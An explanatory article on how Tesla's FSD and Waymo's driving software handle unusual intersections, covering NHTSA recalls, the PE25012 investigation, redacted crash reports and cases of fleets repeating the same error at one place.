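# Self-driving software at unusual intersections and the problem of repeated identical errors

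## How driving software handles an intersection, and what makes an intersection unusual

Driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a car on public roads, with either a human driver supervising or nobody at the wheel. It handles most junctions without trouble, but at some it makes recognisable mistakes, such as entering on a red light, going straight on from a turn-only lane, or setting off out of turn at a stop sign. Human drivers make these mistakes too, and many make them at confusing junctions, but they differ in eyesight, habit and local knowledge. Cars running the same software release don't differ in these ways, so a layout that leads one car to make a mistake may well lead the next to do the same. A *repeated identical error* occurs when different cars, or one car on different days, make the same wrong manoeuvre in the same situation or at the same place.

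Who has to notice such an error depends on the kind of system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, ranks systems from 0 to 5 in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, the software controls both steering and speed, while the driver monitors it throughout and remains fully responsible. At Level 4, the software is responsible for all the driving within a limited service area, and the car needs no driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), first sold as "FSD (Beta)" and now as "FSD (Supervised)", is a Level 2 system despite its name. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, said that the company ships its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and also runs robotaxis without a supervising driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

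Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* makes the Level 2 driver responsible for determining whether to stop or continue at an intersection. It also warns drivers never to predict what the software will do there, because its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". A driver who sees a mistake coming can override the software by braking, steering or accelerating, which is called an *intervention*. If the intervention comes in time, people outside the company may find no trace of the error. People are also poor at this kind of supervision. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, drivers need time to perceive and react, and after the automation has behaved well for a while, they trust it too much and react more slowly.

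A driverless car has no such watcher, so the company must find the error in its own recordings or hear about it from passengers, police or passers-by. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Critic, a program the company runs on its driving logs to flag poor behaviour.

### A left turn, step by step

A left turn at a crossroads with traffic lights illustrates the classical sequence of steps in driving software, as described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). The car first senses its surroundings with cameras and, on some cars, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software then works out where the car is, often by comparing sensor data with a stored map. In the *perception* step, it finds the lane lines and arrows, the stop line, the traffic lights and their colours, the oncoming cars and the pedestrian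 on the kerb, and estimates the position and speed of everything that moves. It also has to match each light to a lane, since the light for traffic going straight may be green while the left arrow is red. In the *prediction* step, the software estimates where each road user will be over the next several seconds, for instance whether the oncoming car will go straight or turn. *Planning* then picks a path through the junction and a speed along it, which may mean waiting at the line, edging forward or going. Finally, *control* converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

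Then the cycle starts again. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, recent versions of Tesla's software take in the surroundings about 36 times a second, far faster than a person can react. This speed helps when a cyclist swerves, but it doesn't correct a reading that stays wrong from one cycle to the next. If perception has assigned the neighbouring lane's green light to the car's own lane, the car will enter the junction on a red light even if its planning is sound.

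### Separate modules, one network, and maps

In the older design, each step is a separate program, or module, with a fixed interface to the next. Engineers can test a module by itself, trace a mistake to it and repair it there. Problems arise when one module passes its output to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a perception module may do well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Hand-written rules are also incomplete, because nobody can list every traffic situation in advance.

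In end-to-end training, a single neural network learns the whole driving task, from raw sensor data to driving commands. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, which training adjusts using examples. Here, training adjusts every part of the network according to how good the final command was. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of FSD. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Elluswamy describes a network that takes in camera video, sound, map and navigation data, and the car's own motion, and returns the next steering and acceleration command.

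The network first learns to imitate competent human driving. It then trains on rare cases, collected by the fleet or simulated by engineers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones. Unusual intersections are a problem for imitation because there are few examples and, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out, humans may respond inconsistently to unusual situations.

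Elluswamy also acknowledged that the network can learn the wrong cause for an action as it reduces a very large input to two outputs. By his illustrative figures, half a minute of video and other input comes to about two billion units of data. His example was a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. In a hypothetical case at a junction, a network might learn to set off when cars in the next lane move instead of when its own light turns green. It would then behave correctly until it met a junction where the two did not happen together.

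Waymo keeps more structure, with a model in three parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, another interprets rare scenes with a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together), and the third uses both to predict other road users' movements and propose a path. An onboard validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo calls this layer independent, but in the company's 2025 description the main model supplies signals for the validation, so a misread traffic light could in principle get past both.

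The two designs are more similar than either side's publicity suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo also trains its three parts end to end. "End-to-end" properly describes a way of training, and a system made of modules can be trained that way. Whether the extra structure is necessary is still disputed. A Waymo vice-president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems fell short of the company's safety bar. Axios observed that higher bars also favor a company with Waymo's head start.

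Neither design prevents repeated errors, because all cars on the same software release have the same modules or network weights. An engineer can often fix a modular system by changing one rule, but fixing a single network mostly means changing the training, retraining, and checking that nothing else got worse. Elluswamy, a developer describing his own product, argued that a large enough network trained on all the data at once avoids the problem of one fix breaking something else, though he added that catching such cases before release still takes good evaluation.

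The companies also disagree about maps. A high-definition (HD) map is a detailed model of the road, prepared in advance, that shows the geometry and meaning of lanes and other features. Waymo uses it as one more input, a sort of memory, which leaves computing power free for new conditions such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. FSD uses map data less and relies mainly on its cameras, but Tesla tells owners to load the latest maps because they make the system more accurate. Good map data helps most at a junction that is unusual but permanent. If the map is wrong or out of date, every car that loads it starts with the same false information.

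### Who goes first at an all-way stop

Traffic lights set the order in which cars cross, but at an *all-way stop*, where every approach has a stop sign (a four-way stop, if there are four approaches), drivers have to settle the order themselves under state law. The Florida Senate's *Vehicle entering stop or yield intersection* (2011) gives the first turn to the first driver to stop. If two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. Section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), has the same rule for ties, but the section does not apply to two cars facing each other when one of them is turning left.

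These rules can easily fail. If four cars stop at the same moment, each has another on its right, so the rule makes all four wait. Two drivers may also each believe that they stopped first. In such cases, drivers rely on custom. JD Supra's *Beware the Four-Way Stop*, a piece of legal advice for motorists, recommends eye contact and hand signals. In Canada, Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* includes another custom, advising drivers to roll slowly forward to show that they intend to go.

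This exchange of movements and signals is *negotiation*. Software can roll forward and respond when another car does, but it cannot make eye contact. In a Level 2 car, other drivers naturally look to the person behind the wheel, who may wave them through just as the software starts to move.

### Kinds of unusual intersection

An intersection is unusual when its layout, signals, markings or control method departs from the common pattern, permanently or temporarily. In the United States, the common pattern comes from a national standard for signs, signals and markings, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. The rule that adopted its latest full edition, in the Federal Register (2023), presents uniformity as the way to make roads safer. But the manual also allows for the individual characteristics of every intersection. The passage reproduced in the City of Raleigh's *All-Way Stop Control*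 leaves the choice of an all-way stop to an engineering study of the site.

Odd geometry is the most visible way an intersection can be unusual. Where five streets meet at slanting angles, perception may connect the wrong lane lines across the wide middle, and planning may then aim for the wrong street or the wrong side of the correct street. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation of FSD, cites owners' reports of a similar problem, in which cars entered opposing lanes during or just after a turn.

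Confusing signal placement mostly affects perception. When a second set of lights hangs a few car lengths beyond the first, the software may read the colour correctly but apply it to the wrong stop line. The shape of the lamp also matters. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* allows drivers to turn right at a solid red light after stopping and yielding, unless a sign forbids it, but prohibits any turn on a red arrow.

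Driving software can mishandle a lane that becomes turn-only shortly before the junction at either of two steps. Perception may miss a worn arrow underneath a queue of cars, or planning may pick the lane too late. Nebot and Berrio Perez list late preparation for turns and inconsistent early lane selection among FSD's reported limitations. A bystander would see the same error in both cases, a car going straight on from a turn-only lane, and repairing the wrong step would not correct it.

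A hedge or a parked lorry can also hide cross traffic. Perception can't detect the hidden vehicles, so prediction can't forecast their movements, and planning must treat the hidden area as unknown rather than clear. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that position, distance or a blocked camera can limit what the system detects. A driver can lean forward to see round the hedge, but the car's cameras are fixed in place, so the whole car has to creep out.

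Other junctions become unusual only for an hour or a day. When a power cut turns off the signals, California law requires drivers to stop and then proceed with caution when it is safe. The perception software must recognise that a dark signal has failed, even if the map lists a working one, and the planning software must switch to rules close to those of an all-way stop.

A police officer waving traffic through a red light is a harder case. The software must identify the officer, interpret the gesture and give it priority over the light. Its predictions will also be wrong if they assume that other cars will obey the light rather than the officer. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret such gestures, but says models of this kind are too slow for real-time control, so they only provide hints to the faster part of the system.

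Whether an intersection's unusual feature is lasting or temporary affects where errors repeat. A strange layout can cause the same mistake at one intersection for years, and a better map entry may fix it. A dead signal or an officer directing traffic can appear at any intersection, so the same error can recur wherever that happens, and correcting the map of one intersection does little to prevent it.

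### How NHTSA handles a defect

An owner who notices an error can file a complaint with NHTSA, whose staff review and publish every one. The agency's Standing General Order separately requires companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 or driverless systems. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*; the agency weighs how often a possible defect occurs and how severe the result could be.

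Most cases start with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which NHTSA demands information from the manufacturer. The agency aims to finish this within eight months, and can then close the case or upgrade it to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed technical study with a target of 18 months. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. The analysis can still end without a finding of a defect.

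The manufacturer must notify the agency of any safety defect, and a *recall* gives owners a free repair or other remedy. For driving software, the remedy can be an update sent over the air, with no visit to a workshop.

A *correction channel* is a way for an observed error to reach someone who can change the software or the map, with a check that the change worked. The federal procedure can serve as a slow one, and companies have faster ones of their own. For example, Elluswamy described a night drive in which FSD passed too close to a pedestrian with a dog and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the recording with newer software in control and confirmed that the car now kept a wider distance. A complaint form alone is not a correction channel, because filing it does not lead anyone to test the next release at the same junction.

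## Federal defect records on Tesla's driver assistance at intersections

Three federal files concern FSD's behaviour at intersections: a 2022 recall, a larger 2023 recall, and an investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025. The recalls required Tesla to describe the behaviour and its remedy in writing. The investigation covers more serious errors, but Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions about them do not appear to be public.

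### Recall 22V-037: rolling through all-way stops

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update to a limited group of early FSD Beta users that let their cars roll through all-way stops. The company called this function a "rolling stop". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the defect notice it filed with NHTSA fifteen months later, covers 53,822 cars. A car would enter the intersection without stopping only if it met seven conditions:

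- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- The car had sufficient visibility on its approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

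If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The rolling stop was a design choice rather than a malfunction such as failing to notice a stop sign. The software recognised the all-way stop, ran through its checks and kept moving, as its engineers intended. Some human drivers do the same at empty junctions, but drivers must still stop completely at the sign. The design also made safety depend on the software detecting other road users. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat the junction as empty and keep rolling.

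Every car with the setting on would behave this way wherever the conditions were met, so the function repeated the same violation by design. It was also easy to correct because nobody had to work out the cause. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on 20 January to disable the function, and planned to start sending the update in early February.

Tesla knew of no warranty claims, field reports, crashes or injuries related to the rolling stop. This is weak evidence of safety, because drivers had chosen the setting and had little reason to complain when the car did what they had asked, even though it broke a traffic rule every time.

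### Recall 23V-085: four behaviours and their remedies

The next recall covered 362,758 cars running any version of FSD Beta earlier than the one containing the remedy. Tesla acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that FSD Beta could, in rare circumstances, break traffic laws or customs before some drivers intervened. It described four such behaviours, three of them at intersections. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* lists a change for each.

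| Behaviour | Change to the software |
|---|---|
| Going through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been showing for a while | Weighs the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the intersection, and the distance the car would cover across it before the light turns red |
| How long the car stood still at certain stop signs, especially with no other road users there | Slows in a more noticeable and natural way on the approach |
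| Changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight | Treats the manoeuvre as a lane change and uses the indicator |
| Adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones | Responds earlier to speed limit signs, and lets drivers set their speed offset only as a percentage |

The yellow-light change addresses the problem directly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and 40 metres from the stop line must brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard but possible on a dry road. If it carries on, it reaches the line in two seconds and takes another second to cross a junction 20 metres wide. With only a second and a half of yellow left, it would enter on red. The software must therefore estimate how long the yellow will last, which is difficult if the light was already yellow when it came into view.

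The stop-sign change is a looser match for NHTSA's concern, which was how long the car stayed stopped. Tesla changed how the car slowed down beforehand. A more definite approach to the line may make the stop more obvious to passengers and other drivers, but the release notes specify no minimum stopping time.

Tesla promised that a car leaving a turn-only lane to go straight would signal first, but not that cars would stay in the lane and turn. The signal gives other drivers some warning but does not correct the late or mistaken lane choice that put the car there.

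NHTSA had raised its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked Tesla to file a recall notice. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall is therefore good evidence of what worried NHTSA, but not an admission that the agency was right. Tesla did not say what caused the behaviours. It had found 18 warranty claims, received between May 2019 and September 2022, that might relate to them, and knew of no injuries or deaths.

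Tesla said the remedy would carry over to all later releases containing FSD Beta. Neither the recall report nor the release notes include test results showing that the behaviours became rarer.

### PE25012: red lights, opposing lanes and turn lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers every Tesla that has had FSD under either of its names, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured 23 people, and none was fatal.

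The agency drew on owners' complaints, crash reports that Tesla filed under the Standing General Order, and media reports. It grouped most of the incidents into three types of error.

| Type of error | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on a red light, not stopping fully, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
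| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some incidents are counted under more than one type of failure in the table and others under none, so its numbers add up to 58, the total number of incidents, only by coincidence. NHTSA cautions that some complaints alleged more than one kind of failure. The complaints column adds up to 42, although there were 44 complaints, so at least two fit none of the three types. The crash-report column adds up to 12, although the agency listed only 11 reports, so at least one is counted more than once.

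The complaints and Tesla's crash reports also cover different events. Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, and most describe a violation without one. Turn-lane errors appear in few complaints but in a third of the crash-report entries. Drivers may not bother to report a wrong lane unless it leads to a collision, or the pattern may be chance. The numbers are too small to rank the errors by danger.

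In all six red-light crash reports, the Tesla entered the intersection and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appeared to have come to a complete stop first, which makes it less likely that the software failed to detect the junction. It may have applied another lane's green light to its own lane, or reacted to neighbouring cars that began to move, but NHTSA has not published a cause. The agency thought the problem might be repeatable because there were repeated incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

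### Did the driver have a chance to intervene?

Tesla says the driver must always be ready to intervene. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself. NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible but wants to know whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no realistic chance to supervise it.

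A car that sets off from a red light at 2 metres per second squared, an ordinary rate of acceleration, will have moved one metre after one second, four metres after two and nine metres after three. The driver may stop it near the line by braking within a second, but if the driver first has to notice the movement, understand it and move a foot to the pedal, the car may stop in the path of crossing traffic.

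Tesla argued in the 2023 recall report that drivers may see from watching the car and the road that they need to intervene, whether or not FSD warns them. But an attentive driver can see a red light without knowing that the car is about to ignore it, and by the time the car moves, the driver has less time to intervene. Tesla's argument works better when an error develops slowly, such as when the car approaches in the wrong lane and the driver can see the arrow on the road.

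The display inside the car shows the driver how FSD has read the traffic light. If it shows green when the light is red, an attentive driver can notice the error early. But if it correctly shows red and the car then sets off, the driver will have been falsely reassured. Some owners told NHTSA that the display showed the wrong signal, and some complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. The agency is therefore examining the accuracy and timing of warnings as well as the driving.

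### Comparing the errors of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 recall and the 2025 investigation both involve turn-only lanes, but the manoeuvres differ slightly. The recall concerned cars that changed out of a turn-only lane to continue straight. The later reports mostly describe cars that drove straight through the intersection from a turn-only lane, or that turned from a lane meant for going straight.

Owners and crash reports still described trouble with turn-only lanes after Tesla issued a remedy for one form of it in 2023. This does not prove that the remedy failed. Tesla switched to a single network between the remedy and the later reports, so the new software may have learned a similar mistake in a different way. It is also unclear how many of the later reports involve older versions, since PE25012 includes cars with FSD Beta.

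The link between the recall and the red-light incidents is less certain. A car that makes a bad decision at a yellow light can end up crossing on red, so some of the 2025 incidents might be related to the yellow-light behaviour in the recall. That behaviour can't explain the cars that stopped and then set off on red. Entering opposing lanes was not among the four recalled behaviours.

### The information request and Tesla's response

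NHTSA asked Tesla about the missing explanations in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, 80 in all. News coverage confused the figures for the increase. Ott compared the 62 complaints with the earlier total of 58 incidents from all sources, and Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, called the rise from 58 to 80 a 60% jump when it is 38%. Complaints alone rose from 44 to 62. Some of that increase may reflect owners learning that they could complain, since the investigation had been in the news for two months.

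NHTSA asked Tesla for its records of complaints, field reports, claims and lawsuits, and for detailed data on each incident. The requested data include the FSD and map versions, the exact coordinates, and the time between any alert and the violation. The coordinates could reveal clusters at particular junctions, and the map versions could show whether the cars involved had loaded the same faulty information.

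For each crash, NHTSA also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how FSD read the signals, signs and lane markings, whether that reading was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. The timeline must include the car's planned movement, the driver's attention status, and any steering or braking by the driver. With this information, an engineer could often tell whether a car that ran a red light had misread the signal or had read it correctly and planned to go anyway. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

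A week before the original deadline of 19 January 2026, Tesla asked for more time on most of the questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the company's reasons. Keyword searches had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, and 8,313 records still needed manual review, at about 300 a day. Tesla also said that answering three large NHTSA requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome". NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February.

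The figure in the headline of The Irish Times' *Tesla reviewing 8,313 potential self-driving traffic violations* (2026) is the number of records that matched a search, not the number of incidents in which a car broke the law. The number of relevant incidents could be far smaller.

NHTSA extended Tesla's deadlines twice more. On 20 February, it gave Tesla until 9 March to submit vehicle data and video files, and on 4 March it gave Tesla until 13 April to submit information about tests and software changes. In its request, Tesla said the two sides had agreed to limit the information due in April to FSD (Supervised). If so, Tesla did not have to include changes made only to FSD Beta, and its answers may not show what happened to the 2023 turn-lane remedy.

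Tesla's substantive answers do not appear to be public. No upgrade, closure or recall in the case had become public by October 2026, although NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation had passed in June. Digital Trends (2026) still listed the investigation without an outcome in an article written after a crash on 13 October.

NHTSA's other investigation of FSD is further along than its investigation of how FSD handles red lights and turn lanes. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects glare, airborne dust and similar conditions that degrade its cameras, and whether it warns drivers in time.

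### The fatal crash at Buena Vista

The public version of a crash report may reveal little, as a fatal crash in New Jersey shows. On the evening of 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, and injured the Tesla's driver and three passengers. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance.

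In September 2026, Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* linked the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The township, car model, month and fatality matched, and the time Tesla reported was within three minutes of the time police gave. The site found no other fatal Tesla crash in the township that month, so the match looks sound.

Tesla marked the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but redacted the software version, the crash description, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public record therefore does not show whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for keeping a car in its lane, mainly on highways.

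Electrek considers FSD more likely because FSD handles stop signs and basic Autopilot does not. But the stop sign alone can't identify the system, because a car using Autopilot would be expected to ignore it, so the same difference could also suggest Autopilot. Electrek itself has documented drivers using Autopilot on roads with intersections that it was never meant to handle. Tesla also has a feature called Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which NHTSA treats as related to FSD in its information request.

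The report gives the Tesla's speed before the crash as 4 mph, which could indicate a rolling stop. Electrek points out, however, that such a low speed fits poorly with a fatal impact and inflated airbags. The figure may come from an earlier moment in the data.

Even a confirmed entry for driver assistance does not establish whether the driver or the software caused the car's movement. Companies must report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have taken over before the crash. A driver can also override the system while it remains on. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), describes a crash in Katy, Texas, in which FSD was active but the driver had manually overridden it.

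None of the 58 incidents NHTSA cited when it opened PE25012 was fatal, so they did not include the fatal Buena Vista crash. The agency may have left it out because it knew the car was using Autopilot, or it may not have had the report in time. Police were still investigating the crash when Electrek published its article.

### Redacted reports and missing denominators

Tesla redacts the same three fields in 99.9% of its crash reports, according to Electrek. Electrek attributes about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports to Tesla, nearly 4,000 crashes, so the redactions have a large effect on the national record. Without the descriptions, outsiders cannot identify the crashes in which a car ran a red light or went straight from a turn-only lane. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases with redacted records.

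NHTSA can see more than the public can, and it described the circumstances of the six red-light crashes when it opened PE25012. The redactions mainly prevent others from checking the agency's selection or finding patterns it has missed. The public also cannot see some answers to the agency's questions. In the visibility case, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version of one Tesla response is available because the company requested confidentiality for all of it.

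Tesla treats the redacted material as confidential business information, but in May 2026 it released the descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported for its driverless system. Electrek concluded from them that the system was not at fault in most, though it found some incidents concerning. Tesla has not released the descriptions in its far more numerous Level 2 reports.

The large number of Tesla reports does not show that its cars crash more often than others. NHTSA notes that companies whose cars can transmit data remotely may report crashes faster and in more detail, while a manufacturer without such data may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Tesla has still filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened an audit of the company's reporting.

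Filing a complaint is also voluntary, so many errors never reach NHTSA, and a frightening near-collision is more likely to be reported than an error the driver corrected calmly. A complaint is an allegation, and the owner may be mistaken about whether FSD was on or what colour the light was. Underreporting makes the count too low, mistaken reports can make it too high, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to say which effect is larger.

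The biggest gap in the records is the number of intersections that FSD handled correctly. The 58 incidents amount to about one for every 50,000 of the 2.88 million vehicles, but this is not an error rate because some cars rarely or never used FSD, while others may have passed thousands of traffic lights with it. NHTSA does not adjust the crash reports for the number of vehicles or the miles they travelled, and manufacturers did not have to supply those figures with the reports. In its comment on the reporting rules, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked the agency for standardised reporting of miles travelled.

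As part of PE25012, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off. If published, those figures could be used to calculate a rough error rate per mile. It would be rough because the number of traffic lights per mile varies from none on a motorway to perhaps ten on a city street. A better measure would be the number of errors per red light or turn-only lane encountered. Even then, the average could be low while FSD makes the same mistake almost every time at a single junction.

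## Reports of the same error at the same place

NHTSA may have found such a junction in Joppa, Maryland, where red-light incidents led it to suspect a repeatable problem. Its investigators had worked on the incidents with the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA) and the State Police before opening PE25012. By the time the investigation opened, the agency understood that Tesla had acted to address the problem at this intersection.

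NHTSA does not name the Joppa intersection, describe its layout, date the incidents or give their exact number. The MDTA's involvement is weak evidence that the intersection is near Interstate 95, perhaps at the end of a ramp. MDTA police deal with crashes on that highway, as an MDTA notice about a collision near Baltimore shows, but the authority could have become involved for other reasons.

Several incidents at one intersection are unlikely to be pure coincidence. NHTSA had about 25 reports of red-light errors from across the country. If these had fallen at random on 10,000 equally busy intersections, the chance that at least two shared an intersection would have been about 3%. (25 reports make 300 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching.) Real intersections are not equally busy, though, and one that many Teslas use every day would have more reports. The investigators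 may also have found more incidents in Maryland because the authorities there helped them.

It isn't clear what Tesla changed. NHTSA's wording suggests a *local fix*, which changes the software's behaviour at one place, such as by correcting the map of the intersection or sending cars by another route. A *general fix* changes the behaviour wherever the same conditions occur. Retraining the network on recordings from Joppa, for example, might also help at similar intersections. Tesla released an FSD update in the week the investigation became public, according to the Pennsylvania news site TribLive, but NHTSA was already describing the action at Joppa as past, so the two may be unrelated.

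Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions about the investigation. NHTSA's information request of December 2025 doesn't mention Joppa, but a full answer should cover it. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change related to the traffic violations, with the reason, the date and any measured reduction in errors. It also asked how FSD handles conflicts between its map and its cameras, and how consistently it obeys each kind of traffic law.

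NHTSA does not mention anyone driving through the Joppa intersection again to check that the fix worked. TribLive reported a complaint from a Tesla owner in Houston, who said that the company had done a test drive but would not correct the car's red-light error.

### What would show a repeated identical error

The Joppa incidents suggest a repeated identical error, but they leave out most of what an outsider would need to confirm one. To show that a fleet shares an error at one place, an observer would need to establish four things:

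- **Different cars made the error.** If the same car fails every time, the cause may be a dirty or badly aligned camera.
- **The cars ran the same software version.** Ideally, they also had the same map data and the same computer hardware.
- **They made the same manoeuvre.** Setting off from a stop while the light is red and failing to stop at all are both red-light violations, but they may have different causes.
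- **Someone knows how many cars passed without making the error.** Ten failures in 20 passes would mean that the next car is as likely as not to fail. Ten failures in 50,000 passes would mean that the software almost always copes.

When several cars on one version make the same error, it shows that they share the problem. Errors that continue from one version to the next are also important, because they show that the company hasn't solved it.

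The observer also needs the number of passes at each place, not just a total. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of FSD results in Europe, includes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities. Each test is an encounter with a particular road feature, such as a traffic light or roundabout. Tesla reports an overall pass rate of more than 99% and no safety-critical events.

Suppose the cars met 230 road features a thousand times each and passed 99% of the time. They would still fail 2,300 times. Those failures could be spread evenly, with ten at each feature, or the cars could fail every time at two features, which would account for 2,000 of them. The overall pass rate would be the same in both cases, so Tesla would have to publish the results for each place to show which was true.

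### Stalled right turns in Culver City

In early March 2026, Waymo cars trying to turn right got stuck and blocked the intersection of Washington and Robertson Boulevards in Culver City, California, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. Other drivers had to change lanes to get past. Witnesses had filmed the problem for several days, and neighbours said it was happening "over and over again". The station also observed the intersection on 4 March.

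The manoeuvre and location are clearer here than at Joppa. But FOX 11 doesn't say how many cars stalled, or how many Waymos made the turn without trouble. An observer could have counted both by filming the right-turn lane for a day.

The cause is unknown. FOX 11 suggested that the kerb, pedestrian movements or signal timing might be affecting the cars' sensors, or that the whole fleet might have a software fault. Waymo had not replied when the station published its report, and no later explanation has turned up.

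Some residents thought recent changes to the road might be confusing the cars. Such changes could still cause a repeated identical error. For example, if the city had moved a lane line that Waymo's shared map still showed in its old place, each car might stop because its map and sensors conflicted. Stopping might be a cautious response for one car, but a whole fleet doing so could block the lane repeatedly.

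Stalls like these rarely enter the federal crash records because the reporting rule described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers only certain crashes. Even when a Waymo crashes, the public version of its report may not identify the intersection. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a public report from Culver City in May 2026 that leaves out the street names. A Waymo in the left lane moved off after the light turned green, began to slow before the intersection, and was in a collision with a passenger car. The Waymo's lane doesn't match the right-turn stalls, but readers can't tell from the report whether the crash happened at the same intersection.

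### Circling cars in Atlanta

Two months later, residents of the Buckhead area of northwest Atlanta complained that empty Waymos had been driving around their cul-de-sacs for a couple of weeks. According to Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, one neighbour said 50 cars had come through between six and seven in the morning. Another tried to block the entrance to a cul-de-sac, and several cars backed up along the street.

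The 50 cars in an hour may have been far fewer than 50 different cars, because a car that circles and returns looks like a new one to someone at a window. The video shows several cars at once, so the cause was not a single faulty vehicle.

Waymo said that it had already worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior" and that it stages cars in areas where people often hail them. Routing software determines where a car should go, while driving software controls steering and braking on the way. Each car in Atlanta could have been obeying every traffic law while following a pointless route. The case shows how easily a fleet can repeat one bad instruction, but it is not evidence that the cars misread an intersection.

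Waymo had an earlier problem at a dead end in San Francisco, while it was still testing with safety drivers. techyes' *Waymo autonomous vehicles stuck san francisco dead end* (2021), a copy of a news report, describes a video in which those drivers steered manually. According to the article, this was a sign that the cars had not mastered the turn. But the manual steering also suggests a routing problem like the one in Atlanta, since the cars still went to the dead end with a person steering.

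### One left turn in Jacksonville, version after version

Chuck Cook, a pilot who lives in Jacksonville, Florida, has tested many versions of FSD at the same difficult *unprotected left turn*, where no traffic light stops the other traffic while he crosses. Tesla North (2022) described his January 2022 test of version 10.9. The car had to creep forward until it could scan three lanes, cross them to the median, and complete the turn into three lanes on the far side. Cook filmed from inside the car and from a drone, and added the car's display to the video, which let viewers compare what the car did with what it had detected.

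Cook thought the creeping was getting better by then, but the turn was still a known weakness. In August 2022, Tesla promised an update to address it, according to Inverse's *Prolific Tesla beta-tester reveals what Full Self-Driving 10.13 needs to fix* (2022). Tesla referred to "Chuck Cook style" turns in its release notes.

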